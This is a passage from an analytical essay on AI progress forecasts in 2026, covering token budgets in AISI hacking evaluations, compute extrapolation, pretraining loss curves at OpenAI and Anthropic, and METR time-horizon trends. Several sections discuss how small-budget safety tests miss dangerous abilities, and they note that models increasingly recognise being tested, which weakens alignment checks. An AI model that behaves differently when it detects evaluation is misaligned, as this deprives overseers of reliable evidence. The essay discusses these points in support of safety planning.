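Only the third version comes close to the example, so the exponent probably describes human time as a function of tokens. *Think Fast* (2026) found a relation in the same direction on other tasks, with an exponent of 0.85, so a tenfold increase in the time horizon corresponded to about 15 times more reasoning tokens.

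The figure of billions of tokens for one week of work still looks too high. AISI later estimated that the simulated company network takes an expert about 20 hours, and agents needed at least 30 million tokens for it. Even with the steepest exponent, a task twice as long, or a 40-hour week, would need only about 80 million. A billion tokens is more plausible for several weeks of work. On Epoch AI's MirrorCode, a test in which agents rebuild existing programs, one model used up to a billion tokens on a job that would take an engineer weeks.

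If this reading is right, testers have to raise their token budgets at least as fast as the time horizon grows. A horizon that doubles every 4.7 months grows about sixfold in a year. The tokens needed to test it would grow 6 to 12 times in that year, unless models come to need fewer tokens for the same work.

Much of the increase in token budgets reflects larger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* predicts that an AI system's costs will rise in proportion to task length up to some point, after which each further gain will take more and more extra compute. In METR's data, Redwood Research found that the cost of AI work relative to human work was not rising at the task lengths each model could complete half the time. AISI's costs were low, averaging about $10 and never exceeding $60 for an attempt capped at 50 million tokens.

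### The time horizon depends on the budget

AISI had earlier estimated, using a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, that the 80% time horizon on its short hacking exercises was doubling every 4.7 months. The best models in July 2026 had a horizon of about 2 hours at that budget and about 14 hours at 50 million tokens. For one recent model, the same increase in budget raised the horizon from about 40 minutes to 4 hours.

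A sevenfold increase is log2(7) = 2.8 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at 4.7 months per doubling. If the trend continued, someone who tested only with the small budget would first see a 14-hour horizon in August 2027, even though anyone willing to pay for 50 million tokens could have reached that horizon in July 2026.

The delay also seems to be growing. For models released over the past year, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper with the larger budget. If the horizon still doubles every 4.7 months with the small budget, it doubles every 4.7 / 1.6 = 2.9 months with the large one. By this calculation, the small-budget test was about 6 months behind in mid-2025 and would be about 20 months behind in mid-2027.

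The next table applies the formula for the time left from the start of the report, again with 160 hours as an illustrative threshold.

| Token budget | Present 80% horizon | Doubling time | Time until 160 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 2 hours | 4.7 months | 30 months |
| 50 million | 14 hours | 4.7 months | 17 months |
| 50 million | 14 hours | 2.9 months | 10 months |

The last row is the least certain, because it depends on a trend through one year of frontier models on one kind of task. AISI also seems to have estimated the small-budget horizon by checking which of its longer runs had succeeded by 2.5 million tokens. An agent told it had only 2.5 million might have used them more efficiently and done better, which would make the true gap smaller. The human times are also rough. AISI's estimate for the simulated company network rose from 14 hours to about 20, a difference equal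 to more than two months of progress at the slower rate. None of these errors looks large enough to close the sevenfold gap.

### Can models use more compute than they trained with?

In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) asks whether extra inference compute still helps a model once its attempts run longer than any in training. Suppose a developer trains a model with chains of thought of up to 100,000 tokens. If a budget of a million tokens doesn't improve its results, its training has set the limit. A model that does keep improving past 100,000 tokens shows what Tillman calls compute extrapolation.

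A few unusually long training tasks shouldn't affect the answer, since a model learns little from them. Tillman therefore defines the training limit N as the compute per task below which 99% of the training compute falls. He then describes extrapolation with two numbers:

- The **ceiling** is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. If a model improves until it uses 20 times N and then stops, its ceiling is 20.
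- The **slope** p compares the gains beyond N with those the earlier trend would predict. If f is the curve fitted to results below N, then performance at a larger amount of compute C is f(N) + p × [f(C) − f(N)].

Suppose a model scores 40% at N, and each tenfold increase up to that point added 10 percentage points. If that trend continued, the model would score 60% at 100 times N. If it scores 50% instead, the slope is 0.5.

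Tillman thinks that o1 and R1 showed no compute extrapolation, and that developers began to master it only in the year before his November 2026 essay, perhaps only in some fields. He expects high ceilings where a model can recognise small steps forward, as in maths and hacking. AISI's finding that models since November 2025 can use far larger budgets fits his dates. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* also describes the best models of April 2025 as levelling off after a few hours of work. R1-Zero's accuracy jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length in training, which suggests that the old limit had been holding it back.

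This evidence is indirect. Developers don't publish how much compute they use per task in training, so outsiders can't calculate N. The newer models may have trained on longer tasks, which would explain AISI's results without extrapolation.

Other data show clear limits. The benchmark plateaus in Ruiloba Portilla's data persist in newer models, though usually at larger token counts, and the gain from each extra token shows no consistent trend. This is compatible with Tillman's account, since a high ceiling can still be finite. Most of those benchmarks also consist of exam-style questions, where a model has less use for extra tokens than in a long task with tools.

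*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that after compacting their context a few times, agents working on one long attempt improved no faster than if they had started afresh many times and kept their best solution. The paper measures improvement by giving an Elo rating to the best solution found so far at each token budget. With repeated fresh starts, this rating rises in proportion to the logarithm of the compute. Expert human programmers in the same kind of contest improved faster, apparently because they learned from the problem as they worked.

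McFadyen and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this. With 10 million tokens in total, three of the newest models did better on FrontierMath in one long attempt than in ten short ones. Both findings can be true. A short attempt may end before the agent has made enough progress on a hard problem, so the first few million tokens are most useful in a single attempt. After that, using more tokens on a fresh attempt may help as much as continuing the first.

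Which of these explains the gain matters little for a safety test, since a user with a large budget can run one long attempt or many shorter ones. It matters more for forecasts. Tillman expects better context handling and teams of cooperating agents to raise both the ceiling and the slope. If agents also learned during a task, as the human programmers did, results from small budgets would be even less useful for predicting what agents can achieve with a large one.

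### Warnings that come late

Developers use tests of dangerous abilities to decide whether to release a model and what safeguards it needs. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens but might reach 30% with 50 million, which could take it past a safety threshold. In the simulated company network, no model would have completed a run in a test capped at 10 million tokens, though some could finish with more.

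A developer that tests only at the small budget may therefore release a dangerous model and not learn of the danger until a customer uses more tokens or a later model shows the same ability at the small budget. By AISI's figures, the later model could take about 13 months to arrive, and the developer may have released several more models by then. If it has let people download the dangerous model's parameters, it can't take them back.

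The same delay affects plans for alignment research. A team that sets its deadline using time horizons measured with small token budgets may think it has 30 months when it has 17 or fewer.

Long runs may also reveal flaws in a model's behaviour that short ones miss. AISI's studies measured ability rather than such flaws. But if a model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing something harmful in every 100,000 tokens of work, the chance of it doing so at least once would be about 2.5% in a run of 2.5 million tokens and 39% in a run of 50 million. If Tillman is right about compute extrapolation, such runs can also be far longer than almost anything in the model's training, so training has had little chance to correct what the model does late in them.

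The evidence for large gains from bigger token budgets comes mainly from hacking, programming and maths, where an agent can run something and see whether it worked. AISI expects smaller gains where feedback is missing, slow or unreliable, and it notes METR results suggesting that scores may not keep rising on all software tasks. A test with a small token budget may therefore be nearly as good as one with a large budget for some kinds of medical advice, but it's a poor guide to whether a model can break into a network. Nobody has comparable curves of performance against token budget for abilities such as long-term planning or research judgement.

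Testers can see part of the problem by running each model at several budgets and checking whether its score is still rising. If it is, METR (2026) considers a score at one fixed level of spending unsatisfactory and suggests reporting how much further spending would add. One measure of this is elasticity, the percentage gain from spending 1% more. In AISI's results, 20 times more tokens lengthened the horizon from 2 to 14 hours. The average elasticity was therefore log(7) / log(20) = 0.65, meaning that 1% more tokens gave a horizon about 0.65% longer.

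Irregular suggests choosing a token budget by tracking the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This is high for small budgets because short attempts rarely succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once most of the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is sensible for ordinary use, but a safety test should go beyond it because a determined attacker might pay for more.

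AISI is also trying to predict high-budget results from small-budget runs. Newer models have been gaining more from the same increase in budget, so multiplying every small-budget horizon by seven would soon give figures that are too low. Until someone finds a more reliable method, testers need at least some high-budget runs on each new model.

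## 2026: OpenAI's pretraining loss falls faster

Larger token budgets get more out of an existing model, but how good that model is depends largely on pretraining. In 2024 and 2025, many people in the field believed that pretraining had stopped producing worthwhile gains. In November 2026, OpenAI published its own loss figures, which show little change for almost three years and then a steep fall from about February 2026. The fall is probably real, but much of its speed may come from OpenAI catching up after a period of poor progress, so it is a poor basis for predicting how soon the next abilities will arrive.

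### The supposed stall

Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, told Reuters in November 2024 that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. A month later, at a machine-learning conference, he argued that pretraining as people knew it would end because there is only one internet to train on.

GPT-4.5 seemed to confirm this. It was OpenAI's largest model when it came out in February 2025, but was less capable than o1, which OpenAI had announced months earlier. GPT-4.5 scores 137 and o1 scores 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 about data Anthropic had released.

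In September 2025, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Until then, each new generation had used far more than the last. Epoch AI attributed the drop to OpenAI being able to gain more at the time by scaling up RL on a smaller model, and it expected later models to use more compute again. The drop therefore reflected a change in OpenAI's priorities and was not evidence that a larger pretraining run would have failed.

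Some people never accepted that pretraining had stalled. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) recalls arguing in 2025 that pretraining was still improving but had become boring, while RL got most of the attention. A third view is that OpenAI tried to scale up pretraining and couldn't make it work. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) calls it "basically common knowledge" that the company failed at this for two years. If so, OpenAI had trouble carrying out large runs, and progress could resume once it fixed the problem.

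### Thirteen models on one set of code

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, reports the loss, which he calls log-perplexity, of 13 OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 onwards. OpenAI measured each model before RL, on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of the training data. Code is more predictable than ordinary writing, so these losses are much lower than Chinchilla's loss of about 2.

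The table adds what each loss means as a choice among equally likely tokens, along with the abilities that Pachocki links to it.

| Model or level | Loss | Equivalent choice | Abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 tokens | fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 tokens | useful chain-of-thought reasoning |
| Models below 0.8 | under 0.8 | under 2.2 tokens | major advances in hacking and maths |
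| A recent model | about 0.76 | 2.1 tokens | answers to open problems in maths |
| Not yet reached | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 tokens | unknown |

OpenAI had been giving its models open maths problems for more than a year. When it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, Pachocki writes, the model began producing important results one after another. He stresses that nobody could have predicted that these abilities would appear at these values, and he doesn't know what will appear at 0.70. OpenAI had the same difficulty with GPT-4, whose loss it could predict far better than its abilities.

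Even in hindsight, the links in the table are loose. The models with lower loss also came later, so they probably had more RL and better tools, and OpenAI may have let them work for longer. The sudden results in maths suggest that the new pretrained model made a large difference, but they don't show that a model with a loss of 0.78 and more RL would have failed to get them.

Two days after Pachocki's post, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, published METR's analysis of the figures. They fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. If t is the time in years since then and L0 is the loss at the meeting point, the fit is:

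- before the break: loss = L0 − 0.022 × t
- after the break: loss = L0 − 0.156 × t

The loss therefore fell about seven times faster after the break. This ratio is uncertain, and 机器之心 gives METR's range as 4 to 10 times. The fit leaves out an unreleased OpenAI model with an even lower loss.

The slow rate is an average of two very different periods. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the loss fell by 0.08 in a year or less. It barely moved over the next two years, and o3, released in April 2025, had a loss of 0.902. The pace in 2026 is at most about twice the pace between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

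### How models improved while the loss stood still

OpenAI's models became far more capable while their pretraining loss was flat. This table lists the loss of five models and their scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, as 机器之心 reports them.

| Model | Loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
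| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Scores also rose without a change in loss across Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 and all had a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's own test text.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2's loss was little different from GPT-4's almost three years earlier. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining and the shift to reasoning models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* supports his conclusion, since the best score on Epoch's index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to RL and reasoning.

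Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a similar change in three of four measures of capability. The exception was based on WeirdML, a programming benchmark that allows a model only five submissions and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL did not prepare models for these conditions. That would also fit Ord's view that much of the benefit of RL comes from letting a model use more compute per answer.

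Pretraining may have improved in ways the loss doesn't show. GPT-4o was much cheaper to use than GPT-4 and reached a slightly lower loss. OpenAI had probably found ways to get the same quality from a smaller model, and used them to cut running costs instead of lowering the loss further.

Pretraining loss is therefore an imperfect guide to how fast capability improves. The index rose about 24 points a year from GPT-4o to o3, when the loss was flat, but about 17 points a year from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, when the loss fell sharply. The comparison is rough, because it uses only three models and includes the first large gains from RL. But METR also found that capability had not accelerated as much as the fall in loss, according to 机器之心. Some of the benefit may come later, since a better pretrained model usually gains more from the same amount of RL.

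### Could the shape of the curve be an artefact?

Ord suspects the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz, who reports this, doubts it but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small. The measurement could mislead in several ways.

One is a change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. OpenAI used one with about 100,000 tokens for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and one with about 200,000 for GPT-4o. A larger vocabulary allows longer tokens, so the same text contains fewer of them and each is harder to predict. If the new tokenizer split the test code into 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would correspond to about 0.96 on the new scale. The drop from there to GPT-4o's 0.904 would be a real improvement that doesn't show in the published numbers. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for this. Dividing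 the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove the problem.

A developer can lower the loss on code by training on more code, without making the model much better at anything else. Pachocki accepts that code is a poor test of the general ability of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what they were trained on. Raschka says pretraining still gains from ordinary details such as the share of code in the training data. If OpenAI raised that share sharply for its 2026 models, the curve would exaggerate their general improvement.

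METR's chart plots each model at its release date, which can also distort the trend because developers can build several releases on one pretrained model. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss and probably share a pretrained model. The flat stretch may therefore contain fewer pretraining runs than models. If OpenAI kept releasing models based on old runs while it worked on a new one, the chart would show the loss staying flat and then dropping suddenly.

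Anthropic's figures give a partial check on OpenAI's, because they come from a different company and test set. Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 paper on power laws and now Anthropic's chief science officer, released them in December. Kaplan (2026) explains them in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and calls the loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for limits on AI development. The two companies' numbers are on different scales, so only the changes in pace are comparable.

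Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. By November an unreleased model had reached 0.225, a fall of about 0.043 a year since April, which is roughly twice the earlier pace. The speedup is smaller if only released models count, as in METR's fit for OpenAI. The best released model, Fable 5.2, came out in September with a loss of 0.237, a fall of about 0.031 a year since April, which is about 50% faster than before.

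Pretraining clearly still works at both companies, since measurement errors are unlikely to have produced the fall in loss at both. But only OpenAI shows the sevenfold acceleration. The two curves could differ in this way if OpenAI got stuck and then caught up while Anthropic improved more steadily.

### Why the loss fell faster

A developer can lower the loss with more compute, better algorithms or better data, and AI systems may be helping with all of these. OpenAI attributes its acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and in smaller part to automation. It also says that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

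gw's account is close to OpenAI's. Around March 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a new model called Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By gw's reckoning, only five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, and a very large training run takes three or four. OpenAI could have solved its pretraining problems, applied the ideas its researchers had built up and then scaled up in a few overlapping steps with compute it already had. gw doesn't claim to know this, but thinks it's the explanation that others have to beat, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

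New data centres may have helped the loss fall faster. A comment on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* had predicted that training compute would keep growing until 2026, when developers finished the first one-gigawatt sites for a single AI company. But OpenAI has not published how much compute it used to train its models, so outsiders can't tell how much of the fall came from larger training runs.

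Larger training runs explain less of the improvement in Anthropic's models. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took under 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. Kaplan credits very fast progress in algorithms, 机器之心 reports. He adds that compute may still be the most important resource in AI research, since developers need it for experiments, RL and making training data.

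It is hard to say how much AI systems contributed. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which Lorica summarises in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

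These numbers are very uncertain. METR's estimates of how much the pace had risen ranged from a factor of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't check the 80% figure.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may simply have gained from large-scale RL, Anthropic later than OpenAI. It points out that OpenAI's capability scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when its coding agents were too weak to explain the change, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Large-scale RL could explain the capability scores, but not a faster fall in pretraining loss, which the companies measure before RL begins.

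The timing is also evidence against AI assistance being the main cause at OpenAI. OpenAI estimates that in March 2026 its agents succeeded on 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 13% of those that would take four to eight. The loss had already begun to fall faster by then, and OpenAI must have designed and trained the first models to show this even earlier. By October, the success rate on the four-to-eight-hour tasks had reached 35%, so AI could contribute more to the next models.

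Cotra, Denain and Cunningham discuss which further data would help explain the faster fall. The most obvious is each model's training compute, and Raschka asks for the same chart plotted against FLOP instead of dates. If the loss fell only as much as the growth in compute predicts, no other explanation would be needed. Loss figures on several kinds of text would show whether the gain was confined to code, and records of who proposed each design change would help measure how much AI contributed.

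Separating compute from algorithms is harder, because some algorithms help more in larger runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which one method brings a gain of 1.1 times in a small run and 4 times in a very large one. Suppose a new method is worth twice as much compute at today's scale and four times as much in a run ten times larger. Adopting the method and scaling up brings a total gain of 40 times in either order, but the order changes how a developer would divide that gain. A developer that adopts the method first would attribute a factor of 2 to the method and 20 to the extra compute, while one that scales up first would attribute 10 to the compute and 4 to the method. To measure how the method's benefit changes with scale, a developer would have to train models with both the old and the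 new method at several levels of compute.

### From 0.76 to 0.70

Pachocki expects more transformative abilities once the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. GPT-6.2 Astra was at 0.76 in November 2026, so it would take a fall of 0.06 to reach the top of that window. The time this takes depends almost entirely on which past period one extends:

| Trend | Fall per year | Time for a fall of 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
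| METR's fit before February 2026 | 0.022 | 2.7 years |
| Average from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.057 | 13 months |
| METR's fit after February 2026 | 0.156 | under 5 months |

If OpenAI was catching up, the middle row is the best guide, because it covers both the stall and the recovery. If AI systems have started to speed up pretraining research, even the pace in the last row could be too slow. Pachocki thinks a rush of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the one he saw in maths, is conceivable as soon as 2027.

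The loss also can't keep falling in a straight line for long, because it has a floor, and nobody knows how high that floor is for OpenAI's code. The next table shows how much the floor's height matters, using the Chinchilla result that ten times more compute removes about a third of the loss above the floor. That result comes from ordinary text and much smaller models, so the figures are only illustrative. "Compute" here includes the effect of better methods, so a method that halves the compute a run needs counts as a doubling of compute.

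| Assumed floor | Compute needed for the fall from 0.904 (GPT-4o) to 0.761 | Compute needed for the fall from 0.76 to 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5 times | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 12 times | 4 times |
| 0.6 | 35 times | 14 times |
| 0.7 | 900 times | out of reach |

With a floor of 0.3, reducing the loss by another 0.06 would take only a doubling. With a floor of 0.6, it would take nearly three-quarters as many tenfold increases as the fall from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra, even though that fall was more than twice as large. In that case, the loss would fall more slowly even if research and spending kept growing at the same pace. Pachocki warns against finding such a slowdown reassuring, because he expects each small gain near the floor to bring a larger increase in ability.

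OpenAI may also be further ahead than its released models show. The unreleased model in its figures had already reached 0.732, only 0.032 above 0.70. At the pace since February 2026, OpenAI would reach 0.70 about two and a half months later, in early 2027. At the older pace, it would take until spring 2028. Pachocki expects today's methods of checking alignment to become less reliable as the loss falls, partly because models will more often recognise that they are being tested. He therefore wants developers to agree not to cross certain limits until they can monitor their models better.

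## From compute growth to dates: forecasts from 2020 to 2026

Extending the loss curve predicts when a model will reach a loss of 0.70, but nobody knows what such a model could do. Since 2020, forecasters have also tried to predict when very capable AI will arrive by estimating how much computation it needs and when a developer could afford it. The date in one well-known early forecast moved ten years earlier within two years. Current forecasts range from 2027 to the 2030s and beyond, depending on whether compute keeps growing, whether AI can speed up research without that growth, and whether benchmark tasks resemble real work.

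### The brain as a yardstick

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote a draft report on when someone could train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knew how much compute this would take, so she used biology to set a range. She estimated that a human brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 FLOP per second. A 32-year-old has lived for about 10^9 seconds, so one person's learning corresponds to about 10^24 FLOP. At the high end, she estimated that nervous systems performed about 10^41 FLOP in total over the course of evolution. She gave weights to these two "biological anchors" and four others.

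The date then depends on three trends. In Cotra's central assumptions, the largest training budget would double every two years, the price of compute would halve every two and a half years, and better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years. If algorithms take two and a half years, the three trends together give 1.3 doublings a year (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.4), or growth of about 2.5 times a year. At that rate, each extra factor of ten in the requirement delays the date by about two and a half years, which puts the two extremes more than 40 years apart. Her median date was about 2050.

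In 2022 Ajeya Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI to about 2040. By then, PaLM had been trained with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which exceeded her lowest anchor for the compute required, and transformative AI had not arrived. But compute and algorithmic efficiency were growing much faster than she had assumed. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the training compute of frontier models was growing four to five times a year. If algorithms also improve 3.5-fold a year, as a later estimate suggests, effective compute grows about 16-fold a year, or tenfold every ten months. A model like Cotra's can therefore estimate the required compute correctly and still get the date wrong by decades.

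Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model added a feedback loop, in which AI that can do some of the work of designing chips and algorithms speeds up progress in both, and its success attracts more investment. His best guess was that training AI able to do every cognitive task would take 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. He assumed this would be 10,000 times more effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) than AI able to do a fifth of those tasks would need. Crossing that gap would take about ten years at Cotra's growth rate, but Davidson's median with feedback was about three. If he is right, people may see only a few years of widespread automation before AI can do every cognitive task, and most of the alignment work has to happen before or during those years.

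Both models center on an estimate of how much compute transformative AI needs, which nobody can check until someone builds it. Time horizons gave forecasters a quantity they could measure every few months.

### What a slowdown in compute would do

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked how much of the growth in horizons depends on the growth in compute. Their model has two equations:

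- time horizon: Y = F(A × C)
- progress in algorithms: dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

C is training compute, and A is the factor by which better algorithms multiply its effect. F can be any smooth function. E is the compute used for experiments. A positive β means that new ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve, and λ sets how much extra experiments help.

Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of algorithms is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If E grows exponentially, that rate settles at the value where the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast:

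growth rate of A = (λ / β) × growth rate of E

Better algorithms are therefore a by-product of compute in this model. Whitfill and colleagues then use two facts. From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon grew at a constant rate, and so did the compute used for research and training. Both can hold only if F is a power law, with some exponent γ. Assuming that training and experiments keep constant shares of the total, the result is:

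growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ / β) × growth rate of total research and training compute

If compute grows half as fast, so does the horizon.

As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two open-weight families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, where the algorithms are nearly the same and only compute varies. The model predicts a straight line on logarithmic axes with the same slope everywhere. The 30 data points covered about four orders of magnitude of compute. One shared slope explained 91% of their variation, and 95% after correcting for models that were too large or small for their training text. However, the line bent slightly downwards at the top, and most of the horizons came from benchmark scores instead of direct tests. They don't consider the evidence decisive.

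The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030, as reported in the press, and assumes that chips will keep getting cheaper at the historical rate. On these figures, OpenAI's compute grows at about its historical pace until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI then reaches a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033, rather than in 2029 as on the old trend. At 80% success, the delay is seven years.

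The delay is longer at 80% because the 80% horizon is shorter today, so more of the growth needed to reach a given milestone falls in the slow period. If growth drops to a third of its old rate three years from now, a milestone four years away on the old trend would still need one more year of growth at the old rate. That growth would take three years, so the milestone would slip by two years. A milestone six years away would slip by six. Abilities that are already close would hardly be delayed, and alignment researchers have the least time to prepare for them.

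Everything depends on leaving researchers out of the second equation. Whitfill and colleagues say that this rules out a runaway in which AI improves its own software without more chips. In an appendix they add labour, human or artificial, with weight α:

growth rate of Y = γ × {[1 + (λ / β)(1 − α)] × growth rate of compute + (λ / β) × α × growth rate of labour}

In an example with λ / β = 1 and α = 0.5, compute and labour at first grow equally fast. If compute growth then halves and labour growth doesn't change, the horizon grows 63% as fast as it did at first. If labour growth also triples because AI systems do more of the research, the horizon grows 13% faster than it did at first. The values are only illustrative, but the example shows that slower compute growth need not slow progress if AI can do enough of the research.

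### How long compute can keep growing

The supply of compute grew quickly partly because much of the necessary manufacturing capacity already existed. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), factories were making nearly 100 million graphics chips a year before ChatGPT appeared, mostly for video games, and could easily switch to AI designs. According to the piece, which gives no source for the figure, the world's AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of 1,000 since the beginning of 2022. That would mean almost fivefold growth a year for a little more than four years, about the same rate as training compute.

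Some of that growth was a one-time gain. Once AI takes most of the output of the advanced chip factories, more chips require new factories, which take years to build, and data centres need new power stations and grid connections. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that power would be the tightest limit, followed by chip production, and that developers could still train a model with about 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030. That is 2,000 times 10^26 FLOP, a level that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below. At 4.5-fold growth a year, that increase takes about five years.

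Funding could limit compute growth before power does. A company that spends $50 billion a year on compute and triples its spending every year would need about $4 trillion a year four years later. The slowdown in OpenAI's projections after 2028 is therefore plausible even without physical limits.

Inference already competes with training for the same chips. Second Thoughts reports that Anthropic had frequent outages in the spring of 2026, and that at least three times the company accidentally made its coding agent worse while trying to free up capacity. xAI let Anthropic use Colossus 1, one of xAI's two giant data centres, because xAI had too little use for it.

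Research agents add to this demand. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on OpenAI's figures, puts the median researcher's use of agents in October at $2,400 a day at public prices, up 62% in a month. The heaviest tenth of users reached about $23,000 a day. If use kept growing by 62% a month, it would be over 300 times higher after a year, so either prices would have to fall very fast or the company would have to ration use. An AI company can add agents much faster than it can hire people, but only if it has the chips to run them.

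### The pace in late 2026

In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates of the 50% horizon with more tasks, and the pace depended heavily on the starting year:

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

Part of the speedup came from the change in tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53 others. On the new set, the estimated horizon fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 for one version of GPT-4 and rose from 138 minutes to 214 for GPT-5. Lower estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models make the trend steeper. With the old tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated how long the others take.

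Forecasts based on the longer trend soon proved too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a January 2026 forecast of a 50% horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours, up from about five for the previous leader. By November, the newest models scored about 40 hours on METR's updated tasks, although these differ from the tasks Cotra had in mind.

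The update by Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks and some that were more open-ended. Newsroom America reports that progress on tasks a program can check remained exponential, but the models were weaker on tasks that needed judgement. For example, they did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments, where RL has no automatic check.

Critics doubt that even the exponential part means much. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that the original tasks involved no other agents, seldom required careful use of limited resources, and rarely penalized mistakes. He also calls the group of people used to measure human completion times small and biased. These are good reasons not to read a 40-hour horizon as the ability to replace an employee for a week. They matter less for the doubling time, because a constant exaggeration multiplies every model's horizon by the same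 factor and leaves the doubling time unchanged.

The doubling time would be wrong if the exaggeration changed with task length. ErnestScribbler suggests that better programmers may have done the harder tasks, a bias that METR's public data can't rule out. The harder tasks would then have taken less time than they would have taken the people who did the easy ones, and the true horizon would have grown faster than METR's estimate. Counting people's failed attempts also raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, equivalent to one and a half to two months of growth at four months per doubling.

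The Epoch Capabilities Index, a second measure of progress, has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024 by Epoch AI's estimate, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. OpenAI's own version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. By that rule, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months at Epoch AI's rate and every 3.7 months at OpenAI's, close to METR's recent estimates. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because many of the index's benchmarks, like METR's, consist of tasks that a program can check.

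### Can AI research outrun compute?

If AI systems were the main reason for the faster pace, the link between compute and progress would be weakening. The best evidence comes from METR's 11 weeks inside Anthropic, which ended in late October 2026. The central result, quoted by Mowshowitz on his blog thezvi, is that Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other sources of uncertainty, METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

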